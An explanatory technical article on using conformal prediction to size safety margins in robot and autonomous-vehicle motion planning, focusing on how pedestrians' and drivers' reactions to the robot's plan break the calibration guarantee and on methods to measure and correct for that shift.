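# Calibrated forecasts in robot planning when other agents react to the robot's plan

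## Why a calibrated forecast can fail once the robot plans with it

Motion planning is how a robot or self-driving vehicle chooses its path. When people or other vehicles share the space, the planner needs a forecast of where they will go. These forecasts are often wrong, so the planner can keep an extra distance, the margin, based on the size of past errors. A growing body of research sizes this margin with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past forecast errors to compute a region that contains the true outcome with a chosen probability. The method works if future errors resemble past ones, but the robot's own driving can make them differ because people react to it.

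The simplest case has one car and one pedestrian who wants to cross in front of it. The car is the ego agent, meaning the agent the planner controls, and its policy is the rule or sequence of controls it follows. *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2023) combines forecasting, calibration and planning for cases like this. A neural network forecasts the pedestrian's path from the positions observed so far. The researchers calibrate once, before the drive, by comparing such forecasts with recorded paths and computing a margin from the errors. During the drive, a model predictive controller plans a few seconds ahead and keeps the car clear of the forecast positions by that margin. It executes the first step, then plans again with a new forecast, and repeats this throughout the crossing.

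### From past errors to a margin

The variant of the method that these planners use is split conformal prediction, so called because it trains the forecasting model on one part of the data and measures its errors on another. With 99 calibration runs and a failure level of 10%, it goes like this:

1. Train the forecasting model and freeze it.
2. Apply it to 99 recorded crossings that it has not seen, and write down for each crossing one number, the nonconformity score, which measures how far off the forecast was. Here it is a distance in metres.
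3. Sort the 99 scores from smallest to largest.
4. Take the score at position (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up, where K is the number of runs and δ the failure level. That is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the 90th smallest score becomes the margin r.

The bound r is the 90th smallest of the 99 old scores, and it holds with probability at least 90% if those scores and the coming run's score are exchangeable, which means that shuffling the 100 scores would leave their joint distribution unchanged. Ties aside, the new score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the sorted order, so it is among the 90 smallest with probability 90/100. This happens exactly when at most 89 old scores lie below the new one, which means that the new error is at most r.

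This argument doesn't depend on how good the forecasting model is or on the shape of the error distribution. A bad model just produces a large margin. However, the number of runs, K, must be at least (1 − δ)/δ, as the survey *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) explains. Nine runs are enough for a 10% failure level and 99 for a 1% level. With fewer, the formula returns an infinite margin.

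### One score for a whole crossing

A crossing is an episode, one complete run of the task, with many time steps. If the score measures the error at a single step, the 10% applies only to that step. A forecast miss occurs when the true motion leaves the predicted region. The chance of at least one miss over 20 steps can be far higher than 10%.

Lindemann and colleagues handled this in their 2023 planner by dividing the allowed failure probability among the steps. If the planner allows a 5% chance of failure over 20 steps, each step gets 0.25%, and each step's margin then needs at least 399 calibration runs to be finite. They had 2,000. Dividing the probability this way makes the planner more cautious than the target requires. In a simulation with three pedestrians, 498 of 500 test trajectories stayed inside the predicted regions throughout, although 475 would have met the target.

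The alternative is to change the score. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, use the largest error over the episode:

s = max over t of ‖ŷ(t) − y(t)‖

where ŷ(t) is the forecast position at time t and y(t) the true one. If the largest error is at most r, every error is at most r. One conformal statement about s therefore covers all the time steps together, and the failure level stays whole. The survey by Lindemann and colleagues compares the two approaches on simulated pedestrians over 20 time steps with a 95% target. Dividing the failure level gave 99.4% coverage on average, and a largest-error score gave 94.6%.

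The largest-error score makes the margin much too wide for the early steps, because errors grow with the look-ahead time and the last few steps dominate the maximum. The survey corrects for this by rescaling the error at each step by a constant computed from separate data, and the 94.6% comes from scores rescaled in that way. A single r in metres is enough for the car and the pedestrian.

### The margin in the planner's constraint

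Suppose the car must never come closer to the pedestrian than some minimum distance b. The planner does not know the pedestrian's true position, only the forecast, so it adds the margin to the minimum distance and requires at every step

distance(car, forecast position) ≥ b + r.

By the triangle inequality, the distance to the true position is at least the distance to the forecast position minus the forecast error. In an episode without a forecast miss, that is at least (b + r) − r = b. The car therefore keeps its minimum distance for the whole crossing with probability at least 90%. Lindemann and colleagues state the constraint more generally, for any safety function whose value changes at most L times as fast as the other agent's position. The planner then keeps that function above L times the margin. For plain distance, L is 1.

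The proof assumes that the planner finds a path satisfying the constraint at every step, but it may not when the margins are large. In the second test, an intersection with four pedestrians in the driving simulator CARLA, the researchers had to soften the constraint so the planner always had a solution, because their model of the car did not quite match the simulator's. The car violated its distance requirement in one of 100 test runs, against a target of at most five.

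### What the 90% averages over

The 90% in the proof is an average over draws of both the new run and the 99 calibration runs. Anyone who builds a real system draws the calibration set once and then uses the resulting margin for thousands of episodes. They care about the coverage of that margin, which may be higher or lower than 90%.

If the scores are independent and have a continuous distribution, the coverage of the margin from a random calibration set exactly follows a Beta distribution, here Beta(90, 10), with mean 0.9 and a standard deviation of about 0.03. A little under half of all calibration sets of this size give less than 90% coverage, and about 6% give less than 85%. The usual guarantee fixes only the mean of this distribution, as *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out, while the lower tail determines how often a calibration set gives coverage far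 below 90%. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) also notes that average coverage of 90% does not by itself imply that the coverage for a particular calibration set is close to 90% with high probability.

A larger margin can provide a stronger, calibration-conditional guarantee: with probability at least 1 − β over the draw of the calibration set, the margin covers at least 90% of new runs. One method in the survey raises the quantile level from 0.9 by √(ln(1/β)/2K). With 1,000 calibration runs and β = 5%, the margin moves from the 901st smallest score to the 940th. With 99 runs, the corrected level exceeds 1 and the margin is infinite. Working directly with the Beta distribution gives a smaller margin. The 95th smallest of 99 scores covers at least 90% of new runs with a probability of about 97.5%. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) uses a calibration-conditional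 guarantee in its planner because, in practice, nobody collects a fresh calibration set before every prediction.

Both versions describe how often the forecast holds across many episodes drawn in the same way, not whether it holds for one particular pedestrian. Both also require the new episode to come from the same source as the old ones.

### When the pedestrian reacts

Lindemann and colleagues stated this requirement as the assumption that the car's controls and path do not change the distribution of the pedestrians' trajectories. They argued that it holds approximately when the car drives conservatively enough to leave pedestrians undisturbed, and they left the general case open. Their tests could not have shown the assumption failing, because they ran the planner against held-out recorded trajectories, which could not change in response to the car. The single violation in 100 runs is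 therefore good evidence for the method only when pedestrians do not react to the car.

Without that assumption, the pedestrian's next position depends on where the car is and what it is doing. We write D(π) for the distribution of the pedestrian's trajectories when the car follows policy π. The 99 calibration runs come from D(π_old), where π_old is the policy the car followed during data collection. The new run comes from D(π_new), which describes how the pedestrian reacts to the new plan. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues point out that data on a pedestrian crossing in front of a slow car are not exchangeable with data from a situation in which the car accelerates.

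The proof fails at the claim that the new score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. The scores can still be sorted to find the 90th smallest, and the triangle inequality still holds. But if the new plan makes the pedestrian harder to forecast, the new score tends to be among the larger ones, and the probability that it lands among the lowest 90 can take any value.

Once the robot plans with the forecast, coverage can take any value unless something limits the difference between the distribution used for calibration and the one that results from the robot's plans. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) prove in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* that coverage falls by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event. If that distance is 0.15, a 90% guarantee shrinks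 to 75%. Their proof also requires the calibration sample to be independent of the deployed predictor, so they draw the sample only after the predictor is final.

A planner has trouble meeting that condition because the calibration runs determine the margin, the margin determines the policy, and the policy determines the distribution of the next run. Collecting fresh data under the new policy does not fix this, because those data give a new margin and hence another policy. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues call this a "chicken-and-egg" problem.

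This circularity also occurs outside robotics. *Performative Risk Control* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a bank that calibrates a threshold λ for granting credit. The threshold changes how people spend, and their spending changes the features the bank uses to predict default. The bank's error rate then depends on a distribution D(λ) that the threshold produced. A cruder mistake in robotics is to calibrate on data that contain no robot. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) criticizes earlier work for calibrating on simulations that contain only humans, because people may treat a robot differently from each other.

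### A worked example

Some arithmetic makes the circle concrete. Let π(r) be the policy that the planner produces with margin r, and let T(r) be the required margin: the smallest margin that would cover 90% of episodes if the car planned with r and the pedestrian reacted to that plan. In other words, T(r) is the 90% quantile of the largest forecast error under D(π(r)). Suppose that, in metres,

T(r) = 0.9 − 0.2r.

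The numbers are invented, and the example assumes a calibration set large enough to ignore sampling error. The slope is negative because the pedestrian is easier to forecast when the car keeps its distance. The forecast is that she walks straight across, which she mostly does if the car stays far away, but she may stop, hurry or step aside if it comes close. Each metre closer the car comes adds 20 centimetres to the margin it needs.

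The engineers first collect data with a cautious margin of 2 m. Under that policy, the required margin is T(2) = 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 m. The calibration is correct, since the pedestrian stayed within 0.5 m of her forecast path in 90% of the recorded crossings. The 2 m margin looks much larger than necessary, so the engineers set the planner's margin to 0.5 m.

The car now passes closer, and the pedestrian reacts to driving that was not in the data. The required margin becomes T(0.5) = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 m. The car keeps only 0.5 m, so it is 0.3 m short, although the 0.5 m figure was correct for the crossings it came from.

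A margin r is large enough for the behavior it produces only if r ≥ T(r). This holds easily at 2 m but fails at 0.5 m, where T(r) is 0.8 m. That 0.3 m shortfall could reduce coverage by 2 percentage points or by 30, depending on how many episodes have a largest error between 0.5 and 0.8 m. The data collected at 2 m aren't enough to determine T(0.5), so the engineers have to drive with the smaller margin, simulate the pedestrian's reaction, or assume a limit on how strongly the pedestrian responds. Recalibrating at 0.5 m would give a margin of 0.8 m and therefore another policy. Whether repeated recalibration converges depends on the slope of T.

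### Margins that are too large, and misses that do no harm

The shift can also make the margin too large. Binny and Dixit simulated vehicles that cross a circular area toward goals roughly opposite their starting points, with every vehicle planning around the others. They collected calibration data while no vehicle used a margin, calibrated once, and then let the ego agent plan with the resulting margin. With two vehicles, the ego agent had no collisions in 200 test runs, whereas it collided in 43% of runs without a margin. However, it failed to reach its goal within 30 seconds in 9.5% of the runs with the margin, which Binny and Dixit attribute to deadlocks.

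Only 0.30% of the forecasts missed, against a target of 15%, but this comparison somewhat exaggerates how overcautious the forecasts were. The researchers calibrated on the largest error in each run but counted misses for each forecast separately, which gives a low miss rate even when no other agent reacts to the robot's plan. The deadlocks are therefore better evidence of excess caution.

With three vehicles, all of which now planned with margins, the same one-off calibration failed in the opposite direction: 40.40% of forecasts missed, against a target of 10%. The share of runs with at least one miss will normally be higher, because each run contains many forecasts. Changes in how the other vehicles drove may explain why the direction of the error changed. With two vehicles, the other one strayed slightly less from its reference path once the ego agent kept a margin (0.08 instead of 0.12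 in the simulation's units of length). With three, the others strayed about three times as far as before (0.72 instead of 0.23), and a forecaster calibrated on their earlier, straighter driving would have had trouble predicting their paths. The direction of the error therefore depends on which agents react and how, so an engineer cannot assume that a margin calibrated on old data will be large enough.

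Yet only 2.33% of the three-vehicle runs with 40% misses ended in a collision. A miss means that the true position lies outside the predicted region, possibly on the side away from the robot. *Learning When to Adapt* (2026), a study of robots in crowds, describes the common case, in which a pedestrian opens up space by yielding and so departs from a forecast that ignored the robot. A robot that treats every such departure as dangerous stays more cautious than it needs to be. The paper also warns that a policy tuned to people who yield may run into those who do not.

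As long as the planner satisfies its constraint, the car can come closer than its minimum distance only in an episode with a forecast miss, though a miss doesn't always lead to such a violation. A valid 10% bound on misses is therefore also a 10% bound on violations. If the bound on misses no longer holds, collisions may still be rare, but for reasons other than the conformal guarantee. In the three-vehicle simulation, for example, the other two vehicles were also steering to avoid a crash.

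## Measuring how much a change of plan changes the forecast errors

Engineers can measure how much people's reactions matter for a particular robot before choosing a method to handle those reactions. They run the policy that produced the calibration data and the policy they want to deploy on comparable episodes, then compare the nonconformity scores. In the worked example, the car keeps a 2 m margin under the first policy and a 0.5 m margin under the second.

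### A randomized test of two policies

On the road, the test goes like this:

1. Freeze the forecasting model, the score and the length of time that the score covers.
2. Define the start of an episode by something that happens before the two policies can differ, such as a pedestrian coming within 30 m of the car's path.
3. At that moment, pick one of the two policies at random.
4. Compute the score of every episode, including those in which the car stopped or a safety driver took over.
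5. Compare the two sets of scores.

The time window matters because each episode's score is its largest error. A cautious car makes the encounter last longer, and the largest error over 12 seconds tends to exceed the largest over 6, even if the pedestrian is no harder to forecast. Takeovers have to stay in the data because they probably include many of the worst forecasts. If the forecasting model takes the robot's plan as an input, its weights must be the same for both groups, even though the plans can differ.

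With random assignment, the engineers test both policies on the same mix of people on average, so a difference in scores beyond chance comes from the policy. If they instead drove the old policy in spring and the new one in summer, any difference would mix the reaction to the car with the effects of everything else that changed, such as more tourists or lighter evenings.

The old calibration data are still useful for measuring ordinary drift. Suppose that a margin of 0.5 m covers 90% of the archived crossings, 87% of current crossings under the old policy and 75% of current crossings under the new one. Then 3 points of the loss are drift and 12 are reaction to the new policy. (These numbers are invented.)

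A company comparing an old policy with a new one should also assign them at random within each site. For *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2026), researchers walked alongside delivery robots in two city districts. In one, people walked fast, rarely looked down at the knee-high robot and often dodged it at the last moment. In the other, people walked at a more relaxed pace, and some who were waiting for food opened the lids of parked robots. If a company tried its old policy in the first district and its new one in the second, it would mostly measure the difference between the districts.

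People who meet the same robot every day complicate this because they learn how it behaves. If the robot switches between the two policies from one crossing to the next, they respond to a mixture of both. The engineers can instead use one policy for a whole day or week at a time, but then they have to count days or weeks, rather than crossings, as the independent units.

At the usual 5% significance level, the test needs about 100 independent episodes per policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in coverage from 90% to 75%. It needs nearly 700 to have the same chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 85%.

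### Paired runs in simulation

A simulator can run an episode twice with the same starting positions, destinations and random seeds, changing only the robot's policy. Taking the difference between the two forecast scores largely cancels out whatever made that episode easy or hard to forecast. If the paired scores have a correlation of 0.8, it would take five times as many unpaired runs to estimate the average difference with the same precision.

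When runs of two policies reuse the same seeds, each simulated pedestrian needs a separate stream of random numbers. If they all share one stream and a pedestrian reacts to the new policy by making an extra draw, every later draw shifts and the two runs no longer match. The pedestrians must also be able to react to the robot. If the simulator replays recorded paths, any forecaster that ignores the robot will have the same errors under both policies, however real people would react.

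In *PopNavShift*, Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used a paired design to study how robot controllers fare among different kinds of pedestrians. They had a language model play 600 fictional people and answer questions about meeting a robot, then turned the answers into walking parameters such as preferred speed, clearance and reaction delay. They replayed 312 encounters with every combination of eight populations of these pedestrians and three controllers, for a total of 7,488 runs. They also ran each encounter once per population without a robot, to compare each pedestrian's walking time with and without one.

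The results depended on the simulated population. When the researchers put the same 202 characters under deadline pressure and changed nothing else, 8.6% of the comparisons between two controllers reversed when measured by the robot's travel time, and 22.4% when measured by the average delay to pedestrians. The researchers did not fit the walking parameters to observed trajectories, so we can infer little about real crowds from these percentages. But the result of a paired test with only one simulated population may not hold for others.

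### Evidence that people react

The recent studies of human reactions measured how people moved, so forecast errors have to be inferred from those movements. Of these studies, *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026) reports the laboratory experiment closest to a randomized policy test. Forty-five people walked back and forth along a hallway 2 m wide while a robot came toward them. The robot used five controllers with each person, in an order balanced across participants. All five controllers used the same forecast, that the person would keep walking at constant velocity.

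The researchers measured how long before the closest point it became clear that the robot and the person would pass at least 0.8 m apart if both kept their current velocities. This was 1.63 seconds with a controller that swung the robot early toward the side on which the two were already starting to pass, and 0.08 seconds with one that only made the robot's destination obvious. People also changed speed more abruptly around the robot when it used the second controller.

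With the second controller, a forecast made one second before the closest point would therefore often have come before it was settled how the two would pass. That suggests larger forecast errors, though Goyal and colleagues did not report them. Some of the difference also comes from the robot, which did 23% of the avoiding under the first controller and 9% under the second. The trajectories from such an experiment would be enough to compute the scores for each controller, which would be worth doing.

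The effect looks smaller in public spaces. *Assessing pedestrian responses to autonomous and personal mobility robots* (Wojcikiewicz, Billard and Paez-Granados, 2026) compared person-robot encounters with person-person encounters in four crowd datasets from Europe, North America and Asia. Turning, acceleration and jerk were almost the same in both kinds of encounter. In the main dataset, the acceleration distributions differed by less than 0.01 m/s².

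The space that people left did change. In the dataset with the fastest robots, pedestrians kept up to 0.23 m more clearance from the robot than from each other when the area was uncrowded, and 0.05 m more when it was crowded. Clearance also grew with the robot's speed, by about 0.39 m for each additional metre per second in uncrowded conditions.

A model that has learned how people walk among people may forecast about as well near a robot over the next half second, since the motion looks the same. Over several seconds, however, small early adjustments can add up to a sideways shift of 10 or 20 centimetres, a noticeable part of a 0.5 m margin. Wojcikiewicz and colleagues warn that their recordings do not identify causal effects. For example, a robot may drive faster where there is more room, and people would then keep further away because of the room rather than the robot's speed. Assigning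 speeds at random would show whether speed itself has an effect.

Drivers seem to react to automated vehicles too. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) uses Waymo's public driving data to compare 706 cases in which a human driver cut in ahead of the Waymo car with 3,172 in which one cut in ahead of another human-driven car. The median gap was 7.58 m for the Waymo car and 9.57 m for the others. The cut-ins ahead of the Waymo car were at higher speeds, but among cases with similar speeds the gaps were still 7.51 m and 9.25 m. However, gaps below 5 m were rarer in front of the Waymo car (9.1% against 14.4%).

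A forecaster trained on cut-ins between human drivers could therefore expect too much space ahead of the automated car. But matching on speed removes only one difference between the two groups, and the data may also have problems. In *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?*, Zhang, Chung and colleagues (2025) advise checking the dataset against independent recordings before using it for behavioral models, partly because Waymo processes the trajectories by an undisclosed method and does not quantify their errors.

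Field experiments on drivers have had mixed results. According to the summary in *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (2025), one found that drivers behaved differently behind an automated vehicle only when they could recognize it as one. In another, with 18 participants, drivers accepted smaller gaps and kept shorter headways near automated vehicles, but their car-following behavior showed no significant difference. So reactions large enough to matter are plausible in both crowds and traffic, but none of these studies gives a number that an engineer could use for a different robot.

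### How much coverage a shift can cost

Once there is an estimate of the shift, the total variation bound introduced earlier turns it into a worst case for coverage. Let P be the distribution of scores that produced the calibration data and Q the distribution under the new policy. The distance d(P, Q) limits how far their probabilities can differ for any event, including "the score is at most r", so for any margin r

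Q(s ≤ r) ≥ P(s ≤ r) − d(P, Q).

With a 90% target and a distance of 0.15, average coverage under the new policy is at least 0.9 − 0.15 = 0.75. The actual loss may be much smaller. Even at a distance of 0.15, coverage doesn't fall if the new policy only turns very small errors into slightly larger ones that still fit inside the margin.

The margin r affects the policy, so Q depends on r. The derivation still holds because the inequality applies to each r separately. But 0.15 must bound the distance for every margin that the calibration could have produced, and a test at 0.5 m alone does not establish that. For untested margins, engineers need further assumptions, such as a limit on how far a person's path moves when the robot's plan changes by a given amount.

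Statisticians have several versions of this bound. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) contains the version derived here. An earlier version, from *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022), also covers scores that depend on each other. For independent scores, however, it subtracts twice the distance from the guaranteed coverage, so in the example it would guarantee only about 60%.

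Paul and Kuchibhotla (2026), in *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics*, prove a tighter result for independent, continuous scores. The loss is at most the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest vertical gap between the two cumulative distribution curves. This distance is never more than the total variation distance, because it considers only events of the form "the score is at most r", which are the only events that matter for a margin.

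The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is also much easier to estimate than the total variation distance. Total variation covers every possible event, so estimating it from finite samples of continuous scores requires assumptions about the densities. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance can be estimated, though with considerable error, by plotting the cumulative distribution of each sample and measuring the largest vertical gap between the two curves. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality bounds how far each curve is likely to be from the true one. With 500 episodes per policy and a measured gap of 0.02, the true gap is at most about 0.15, at 95% confidence.

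If the engineers have already fixed the margin and the policy, they can count misses instead of estimating a distance. Fifty misses in 500 episodes under the new policy give a 95% confidence interval for the miss rate of roughly 7.5% to 13%, which is much more precise than what a distance gives from the same data. A distance is more useful when the margin hasn't been chosen yet. Both the distance and the miss rate are averages over all the situations in the test, so they can hide a large shift in a subset such as very close encounters. This is one reason to compute bounds separately for each region.

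### Raising the margin to cover a bounded shift

An engineer who can bound the shift can also enlarge the margin in advance. Robust conformal prediction chooses the smallest margin that still reaches the target under every score distribution within a given distance of the calibration distribution. *Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) derives such margins for a family of distance measures that includes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The KL divergence of a distribution Q from a distribution P is the average, over scores drawn from Q, of the logarithm of the ratio of the score's likelihood under Q to its likelihood under P.

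Pinsker's inequality connects it to the total variation distance:

d(P, Q) ≤ √(KL/2).

A KL divergence of 0.02 therefore limits the total variation distance to √0.01 = 0.1, so an ordinary 90% margin keeps at least 80% coverage. Sizing the new margin from this bound would be wasteful, however, because offsetting a possible loss of 10 percentage points would mean raising the quantile from 90% to 100%, and the 100% quantile is infinite for many error distributions.

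Cauchois and colleagues show that the exact answer is much milder. For a margin, all that matters is how much probability lies below it and how much above. The worst case within the KL limit moves probability from below to above and leaves the proportions on each side unchanged. The problem thus reduces to comparing two biased coins. To keep 90% coverage, one looks for the highest quantile level β that satisfies

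0.9 ln(0.9/β) + 0.1 ln(0.1/(1 − β)) ≤ KL.

For a KL divergence of 0.02, β is about 0.949, so with 99 calibration runs the planner would use the 95th smallest score instead of the 90th. The table shows results for several sizes of shift, ignoring sampling error.

| KL divergence | Coverage an ordinary 90% margin keeps, by Pinsker | The same, calculated exactly | Quantile level that restores 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
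| 0.005 | 85.0% | 86.9% | 92.7% |
| 0.02 | 80.0% | 83.5% | 94.9% |
| 0.05 | 74.2% | 79.3% | 96.9% |
| 0.10 | 67.6% | 74.3% | 98.3% |

The extra margin needed depends on the tail of the error distribution. If the errors follow an exponential distribution, going from the 90% to the 94.9% quantile makes the margin 29% larger. The number of calibration runs also limits how large a shift the margin can cover. With 99 runs, even a margin equal to the largest score guarantees 90% coverage only up to a KL divergence of about 0.14.

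The main difficulty is choosing the limit. Cauchois and colleagues offer a way to estimate plausible shifts, but they describe it as heuristic and developed it for prediction problems in which the predictor does not influence the data. In addition, if people's reactions to the new policy produce errors that were impossible under the old one, for example when a pedestrian jumps backwards, the KL divergence is infinite, so no finite limit covers the shift.

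### Estimating the shift during a drive

The size of the shift probably changes from moment to moment, since a car 5 m away affects a driver more than one 30 m away. A fixed limit on it has to cover the worst moment, so it makes the robot too cautious the rest of the time. *Robust Conformal Prediction for Adaptive Motion Planning Among Interactive Agents* (Prashar, 2024), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, was an early attempt to estimate the shift while the car drives.

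The planner forecasts the other vehicles' paths for the next 2 seconds. At each step it also compares their latest positions with the forecasts it made up to 2 seconds earlier. If the error exceeds a threshold derived from the calibration errors, the planner treats the vehicle as an outlier and enlarges its region. To decide by how much, it needs a sample of errors under interaction, which it does not have. It therefore makes one up by enlarging every calibration error R according to the distance d between the two vehicles:

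R′ = R / (1 − γ exp(−d²/2h²)).

Prashar calls this an interaction potential and sets γ to 0.2 and h to 8. An estimator then computes the KL divergence between the enlarged errors and the original ones. It uses nearest-neighbor distances to compare how densely each of the two samples lies around the enlarged errors. Robust conformal prediction uses this divergence to compute a new prediction region, and a model predictive controller plans around that region.

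The observed reaction thus determines only whether the region grows, and the formula sets the amount, whether the other driver is yielding or speeding up. Under the formula, every error is about 14% larger at 8 m. If errors did grow this way, the region should also grow by 14%, and no KL divergence would be needed. With exponentially distributed errors and the thesis's 80% target, using the KL divergence enlarges the region by about 18%. The extra enlargement protects against other shifts with the same divergence, but it adds no information about how this driver reacts.

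Prashar tested the planner in BITS, a traffic simulator in which the other vehicles follow a policy learned from human driving. To create a shift, he varied their speeds by up to 20% from those the policy had planned and added new vehicles near the car every 4 seconds. The adaptive planner's coverage was 77% against a target of 80%, compared with 70% for a planner that did not account for the shift. A planner that always assumed a very large shift reached 93%, but it was in a collision or off the road in 24% of time steps, compared with 16% for the adaptive planner and 22% for the one that did not account for the shift.

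Selectively enlarging the regions helped, at least in this simulator. But the experiment is weak evidence that the method measures reactions to the car, because the speed changes Prashar injected did not depend on what the car did. Failure rates of 16% are also far too high to support a claim of safety, whatever the coverage.

Judging by the thesis's results, a planner probably could not replace the assumed formula with an estimate from the errors it observes. The detector flagged 31% of cases with the shift, but it also flagged 21% when the other vehicles followed recorded behavior, with no shift. That 21% is about what one would expect with an 80% target. If shifted and unshifted driving were equally common, only about 60% of alarms would come from shifted driving.

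More observations of the same vehicle would help, but too few are available. Distinguishing a 31% rate from a 21% rate with reasonable reliability requires about 110 independent scores. A vehicle that stays nearby for a whole 20-second scene gives about 100 scores at the planner's 0.2-second steps, but each score covers the previous 2 seconds, so only about ten don't overlap. Estimating a whole distribution is even harder. Prashar was able to run the nearest-neighbor estimator on 3,500 error samples because the formula can produce any number of them.

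A planner therefore cannot learn how much a driver reacts from that driver's forecast errors in a single encounter. It can pool scores from many encounters, but the pooled estimate describes the average driver at a site and may be wrong for the driver ahead. *Learning When to Adapt* notes that people's responses to a robot vary across individuals, places and times.

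## Calibrating on reactions to the plan that will be executed

A planner that adjusts its forecasts only after they fail accounts for a person's reaction too late and from too little data. It can instead estimate how large the errors would be under a plan before committing to it. Researchers have tried three ways to do this: simulating people's reactions to the plan, making the plan an input to the forecast and calibrating separately for different kinds of plan, and reweighting old data to match what the new policy would produce.

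### Simulating the reactions

Huang, Ji and colleagues simulate the reactions in *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation*. Their robot has to reach a goal among 5 to 20 people. Each time it plans, it goes through a loop:

1. A frozen neural network forecasts everyone's position for the next five time steps, or 1.25 seconds.
2. A model predictive controller plans a path with all margins set to zero.
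3. A simulator runs the crowd several times while the robot follows that path. The simulated people have random goals and steer around the robot and each other.
4. The algorithm measures the network's errors on these simulated paths. For each of the five steps, the 95% quantile of the errors becomes the new margin.
5. The controller plans again with the new margins. A penalty for departing from the previous plan keeps the margins from swinging back and forth.
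6. Steps 3 to 5 repeat until the plan and margins settle or the algorithm reaches its limit on rounds. The robot then executes the beginning of the last plan.

The last plan therefore uses margins calibrated on reactions to the plan before it. In the worked example, where T(r) = 0.9 − 0.2r, the loop starts at r = 0 and finds a required margin of 0.9 m. The car then plans with 0.9 m, although the pedestrian's reaction to that plan requires only 0.72 m. After a second round the car keeps 0.72 m, but the required margin is now 0.756 m, so the car's margin is 3.6 cm too small. The two margins are equal only at convergence. The paper's safety theorem assumes convergence, and Binny and Dixit give conditions for it.

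As a simple safeguard, the robot could simulate the crowd once more with the final plan and count how often people leave the plan's margins. If that happens too often, the robot can use an earlier plan that passed the same check, or stop.

Huang and colleagues compared their method with an offline baseline, which calibrates once on a simulated crowd without a robot, and with two versions of adaptive conformal prediction, which updates the margin during the run according to whether each forecast held. They ran each method 100 times with ten people. The robot executed either one or five steps of each plan before planning again. In the table, success means reaching the goal without a collision, and coverage is the share of five-step forecasts for which the person stayed within the margins at every step.

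| Source of the margins | Coverage (five steps executed) | Success | Time to goal | Coverage (one step executed) | Success | Time to goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline, crowd without a robot | 85% | 99% | 11.35 s | 82% | 100% | 11.25 s |
| Adaptive, misses averaged over people | 89% | 99% | 11.60 s | 91% | 98% | 11.58 s |
| Adaptive, one miss counts for everyone | 91% | 98% | 11.66 s | 96% | 96% | 12.95 s |
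| Simulated reactions, three rounds | 93% | 98% | 11.12 s | 90% | 97% | 11.33 s |

Simulating the reactions gave the best coverage and the shortest time when the robot executed five steps at a time. There was no clear evidence in 100 runs that it reduced collisions. The offline baseline had the lowest coverage in both settings but the fewest failures in one of them, which again shows that forecast misses and collisions are only loosely connected.

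The experiment is also a weak test of the guarantee. With a 5% failure level at each of five steps, the guaranteed coverage over all five is only 75%, and even the offline baseline exceeded that. For the whole crowd, the theorem adds up the failure levels over people and steps. With ten people and five steps, the total is 250%, so the theorem gives no guarantee. A 90% guarantee for all ten people would require a failure level of 0.2% per person and step. A finite margin would then require at least 499 independent errors, which a simulator could supply.

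When the robot replans after every step, the simulated people have reacted to a plan that the robot may drop after 0.25 seconds. To calibrate for what the robot will really do, the simulator would have to run the whole planner at every step of each simulated episode, which is much slower than having the robot follow a fixed path.

### What simulated people leave out

Even at convergence, the coverage holds only for the simulated people. Huang and colleagues steer these people with ORCA (optimal reciprocal collision avoidance), an algorithm that computes collision-free velocities for a group of agents and assumes that any two of them share the work of avoiding a collision equally. They used ORCA for both calibration and testing. One round of the loop worked as well as ten, and two simulated episodes per round worked as well as 64, as one would expect if the test contains nothing that the calibration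 left out. Huang and colleagues attribute the success of a single round to using the same model for both.

Real people may not share collision avoidance equally with the robot. In the hallway experiment by Goyal and colleagues, the person did almost all of the avoiding when the robot used one of the controllers. If people swerve further than ORCA predicts, a margin calibrated on ORCA will be too small.

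Huang and colleagues expect that closing the gap to real behavior will take more rounds, which they leave to future work. More rounds can't correct errors in the simulator, though they can make the plan consistent with it. If the simulated people always step aside, for example, the loop converges to a margin suited to people who do. The total variation bound applies here too, using the distance between the distributions of simulated and real scores under the new plan. Measuring that distance directly would require executing the new plan among real people, which the simulation was meant to avoid.

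Engineers can still catch some bad simulators by starting simulated episodes from recorded situations, running the robot's old policy, and comparing the simulated scores with the recorded ones. A simulator that fails this test is unsuitable for calibration, but one that passes may still be wrong about the new plan, since simulated people who react realistically to a car 2 m away can react unrealistically to one 0.5 m away. Calibrating on one pedestrian model and testing on another would show how much the margin depends on the choice of model.

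### Forecasts that take the plan as an input

A planner doesn't need to simulate a crowd at every step if its forecasting model accounts for the robot's plan. *INTERACT* (2026) notes that most models forecast from past motion alone, and shows how to adapt an existing step-by-step model to a given plan without retraining it. In the simulations of *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026), a planner that compared forecasts for many possible robot paths drove more safely and efficiently than planners that made their forecasts before planning.

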